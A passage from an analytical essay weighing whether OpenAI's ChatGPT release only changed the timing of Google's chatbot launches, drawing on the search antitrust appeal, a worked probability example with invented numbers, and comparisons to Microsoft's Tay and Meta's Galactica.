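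Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026), and the Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Google argues that it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the search engine that was best for their users (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government wants a ban on the payments, and warns that generative AI may lose its chance to challenge Google if Google can keep spending its monopoly profits to hold off new rivals. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

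Mehta's findings stand for now, but a reversal could weaken them as evidence of how Google behaves without rivals. Google disputes his definition of the search market. If the appeals court agrees with Google, that would suggest the company had more competition before 2022 than he thought. Pichai had named Amazon, Facebook and TikTok among Google's competitors two months before ChatGPT's release. A reversal on the law of exclusive contracts would matter much less here, because it would not necessarily change the facts about how Google treated its users.

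The U.S. Department of Justice brief cites the 2024 ruling for the claim that Google systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, including for several years after it had a legal duty to keep them, and trained employees not to create "bad" evidence. The record contains no forecast of lost advertising revenue, even after a long lawsuit. That absence would normally count against the theory that Google withheld LaMDA to protect search, but it counts for less if Google was deleting messages and telling its staff to be careful about what they wrote down.

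### Three views of what OpenAI changed

The court's findings give a stronger reason to think that OpenAI changed only the timing than the best-known one, Pichai's statement that Google would have launched a few months later. AI answers led people to search slightly more and barely affected commercial queries. Google could have learned this from a modest trial in one country, even without a rival. It would then have had a reason to release AI products, since they strengthened the business that executives had wanted to protect. Google was already building such products and slowly widening access to them.

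That argument works well for AI answers inside the search engine but less well for an open chatbot. Executives had refused to release one mainly because they feared what it might say, and higher search revenue would not have made LaMDA more truthful. The argument also cannot explain why Google lowered its standards within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Others think OpenAI ended a standstill. In the autumn of 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a capable chatbot but were holding it back, Google to protect its reputation and Anthropic because it feared starting a race. Both could keep waiting as long as no other company's chatbot succeeded. When ChatGPT did, Google saw that the public would forgive mistakes, and Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by waiting. Within four months both had released their chatbots. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the resulting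 competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how people would use and misuse them.

The standstill was fragile, though. A rumour was enough to make Altman break it within two weeks, and he had been thinking of breaking it in March anyway. It also depended on every company that could build a good chatbot holding back, and the number of such companies was growing.

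The third view is that someone would have released a popular chatbot soon whatever OpenAI did. Its supporters can point to six efforts in 2022. Meta released BlenderBot and Galactica, Character.AI opened to the public, Anthropic trained Claude, and OpenAI had its super-assistant and Schulman's chat interface. They can argue that with so many attempts, one was likely to succeed, and OpenAI happened to be first.

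But three of those six came from OpenAI or from people who had left it, and the public did not take to Meta's two in the same way. Character.AI attracted users without visibly worrying Google. The list is good evidence that chatbots would have reached the public, but weaker evidence that one would have become popular enough as a place to ask questions to change Google's policy.

Which view is right depends on the scenario. If OpenAI had only held ChatGPT back, a popular chatbot would almost certainly have followed soon, most likely from OpenAI itself. If OpenAI had never existed, the standstill would probably have lasted another one to three years. The claim that only the timing changed fits AI answers in search and the joint model that became Gemini, both of which Google had its own reasons to build, but it does not fit the way Google launched Bard.

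### How much a hurried launch should change one's mind

Google cut its launch review short when it was racing OpenAI. This is weak evidence that the company was always careless, though people who already distrusted it may take it as proof. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the evidence is weak.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Google is careless even without rivals. A careless company that faces a strong rival will almost certainly shorten its reviews, so the chance of that is 95 per cent. Many companies that are careful when left alone will also shorten their reviews under such pressure, so the chance for a careful company is 70 per cent.

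Suppose 1,000 careless companies and 1,000 careful ones come under pressure from a rival, and 950 of the careless ones and 700 of the careful ones shorten their reviews. Careless companies then make up 58 per cent of the 1,650 that do so. Someone who thought Google equally likely to be careless or careful should raise the probability that it is careless to only 58 per cent after seeing it hurry. The evidence is weak because pressure leads most companies of both kinds to shorten their reviews.

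Google's conduct before ChatGPT is more informative, because the company was under little pressure then. Suppose the probability of withholding a working chatbot for years was 0.3 for a careless company and 0.8 for a careful one. Then 285 of the 950 careless companies and 560 of the 700 careful ones would also have withheld it. Careless companies make up 34 per cent of those 845. The person who began undecided would now think that Google is probably not careless when left alone, even after counting the rushed launch of Bard against it.

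Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which kind of company Google is, so careful companies that withheld a chatbot must be just as likely to shorten a review later as careful companies that did not. That may be false, because a company cautious enough to withhold a chatbot for years may also be better at resisting pressure from a rival. If only 60 per cent of such companies would have shortened their reviews, Google's haste counts slightly more against it, and the answer rises from 34 to 37 per cent.

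The figure of 0.3 matters far more. It is based on the assumption that a careless company would usually have released the chatbot. If the Justice Department is right that Google was protecting its search revenue, a careless Google would have withheld the chatbot too. Raising the 0.3 to 0.7 brings the answer to 54 per cent, close to where the person started. The answer therefore depends mostly on why Google held LaMDA back, which is disputed, and the many reports about the rushed months of 2023 can do little to settle that dispute.

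### Review time without any pressure

It is hard to work out what Google would do without rivals, even knowing how it reacts to them. Suppose, as another invented example, that pressure from rivals is measured on a scale, and that Google reviews a product for four months when the pressure is 1 and for one month when it is 3. These two observations show that review gets shorter as pressure rises, but not how long it would take at a pressure of zero, which nobody has observed.

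Several rules fit both observations exactly but predict different review times at zero pressure. If each unit of pressure shortens review by a month and a half, review at zero would take 5.5 months. If each unit halves the time, it would take eight months. If Google ignores rivals until the pressure reaches 2 and then cuts review to one month, it would take four.

| Rule | Pressure 0 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 3 |
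|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.5 months | 4 months | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| Threshold at 2 | 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Halving | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |

An observation at a pressure of 2 would show whether Google's response grows in a straight line with pressure or begins only past a threshold. The record offers something similar, because Google ignored GPT-3 and Character.AI and then reacted quickly to ChatGPT. That pattern looks more like a threshold, and Google's slow reaction to Anthropic's lead in coding also fits a threshold. If Google follows a threshold rule, its conduct before ChatGPT is a good guide to what it would do with no rivals.

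Under all three rules, review never gets shorter as pressure falls. Mehta's findings give some reason to doubt that, because a company that cannot lose users has less need to check its products. Review time might rise as pressure falls from 3 to 1 and then drop again near zero, perhaps to two months, and the two observations don't rule this out. The code red and Bard show how Google reacts under high pressure, and the years from 2020 to 2022 show how it reacts under low pressure. Search is the only large business in which Google has come close to having no rivals.

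### Google and other profit-driven companies

Even a perfect account of how Google would have acted without OpenAI would describe only one very unusual company. Google paid more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and it could afford to wait years before earning anything from LaMDA. Ramzanali and Thayer argue that the search monopoly supplied the money, computing power and data with which Google built its AI. They want the courts to break Google up and have filed a brief in the appeal, so they have reason to stress these advantages, but few people would deny that the advantages are large.

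Being late also hurts Google less than it hurts most companies, because Google can add a new product to services that billions of people already use. Goldman writes that Google released Gemini 3 across much of its product range on the first day, including its fastest deployment into search so far. By May 2026 more than 43 per cent of Google searches returned an AI Overview, according to Ramzanali and Thayer. In August, Google announced that Gemini had a billion monthly users, five days after OpenAI announced the same for ChatGPT. Google also owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would earn something even if one of them won.

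Most profit-driven companies have no such cushion and would lose more by waiting. They also have less to lose from an embarrassing chatbot, because fewer people depend on them for correct answers. Both differences suggest a typical company would have released a chatbot sooner than Google and with less checking.

Microsoft's and Meta's chatbot releases before ChatGPT support the same conclusion. Microsoft released Tay in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old, and Meta released BlenderBot and Galactica before ChatGPT came out. Tay and Galactica lasted three days or less. Neither company was responding to a popular rival, so these launches are clearer evidence of how ordinary companies act without that pressure than anything Google did in 2023. But three products are a small sample, and companies that quietly cancel a bad chatbot do not make the news. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that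 such failures had made the big technology companies skittish, so by 2022 a typical company may have been more careful than in 2016.

Google's peculiarities, including its monopoly and its caution, seriously limit what its record can show about how profit-driven companies in general treat dangerous technology. They matter less to the question of who would have led AI development if OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, because Google itself would almost certainly have led for some years. The first company to challenge it would probably have behaved more like Microsoft with Tay or Meta with Galactica.
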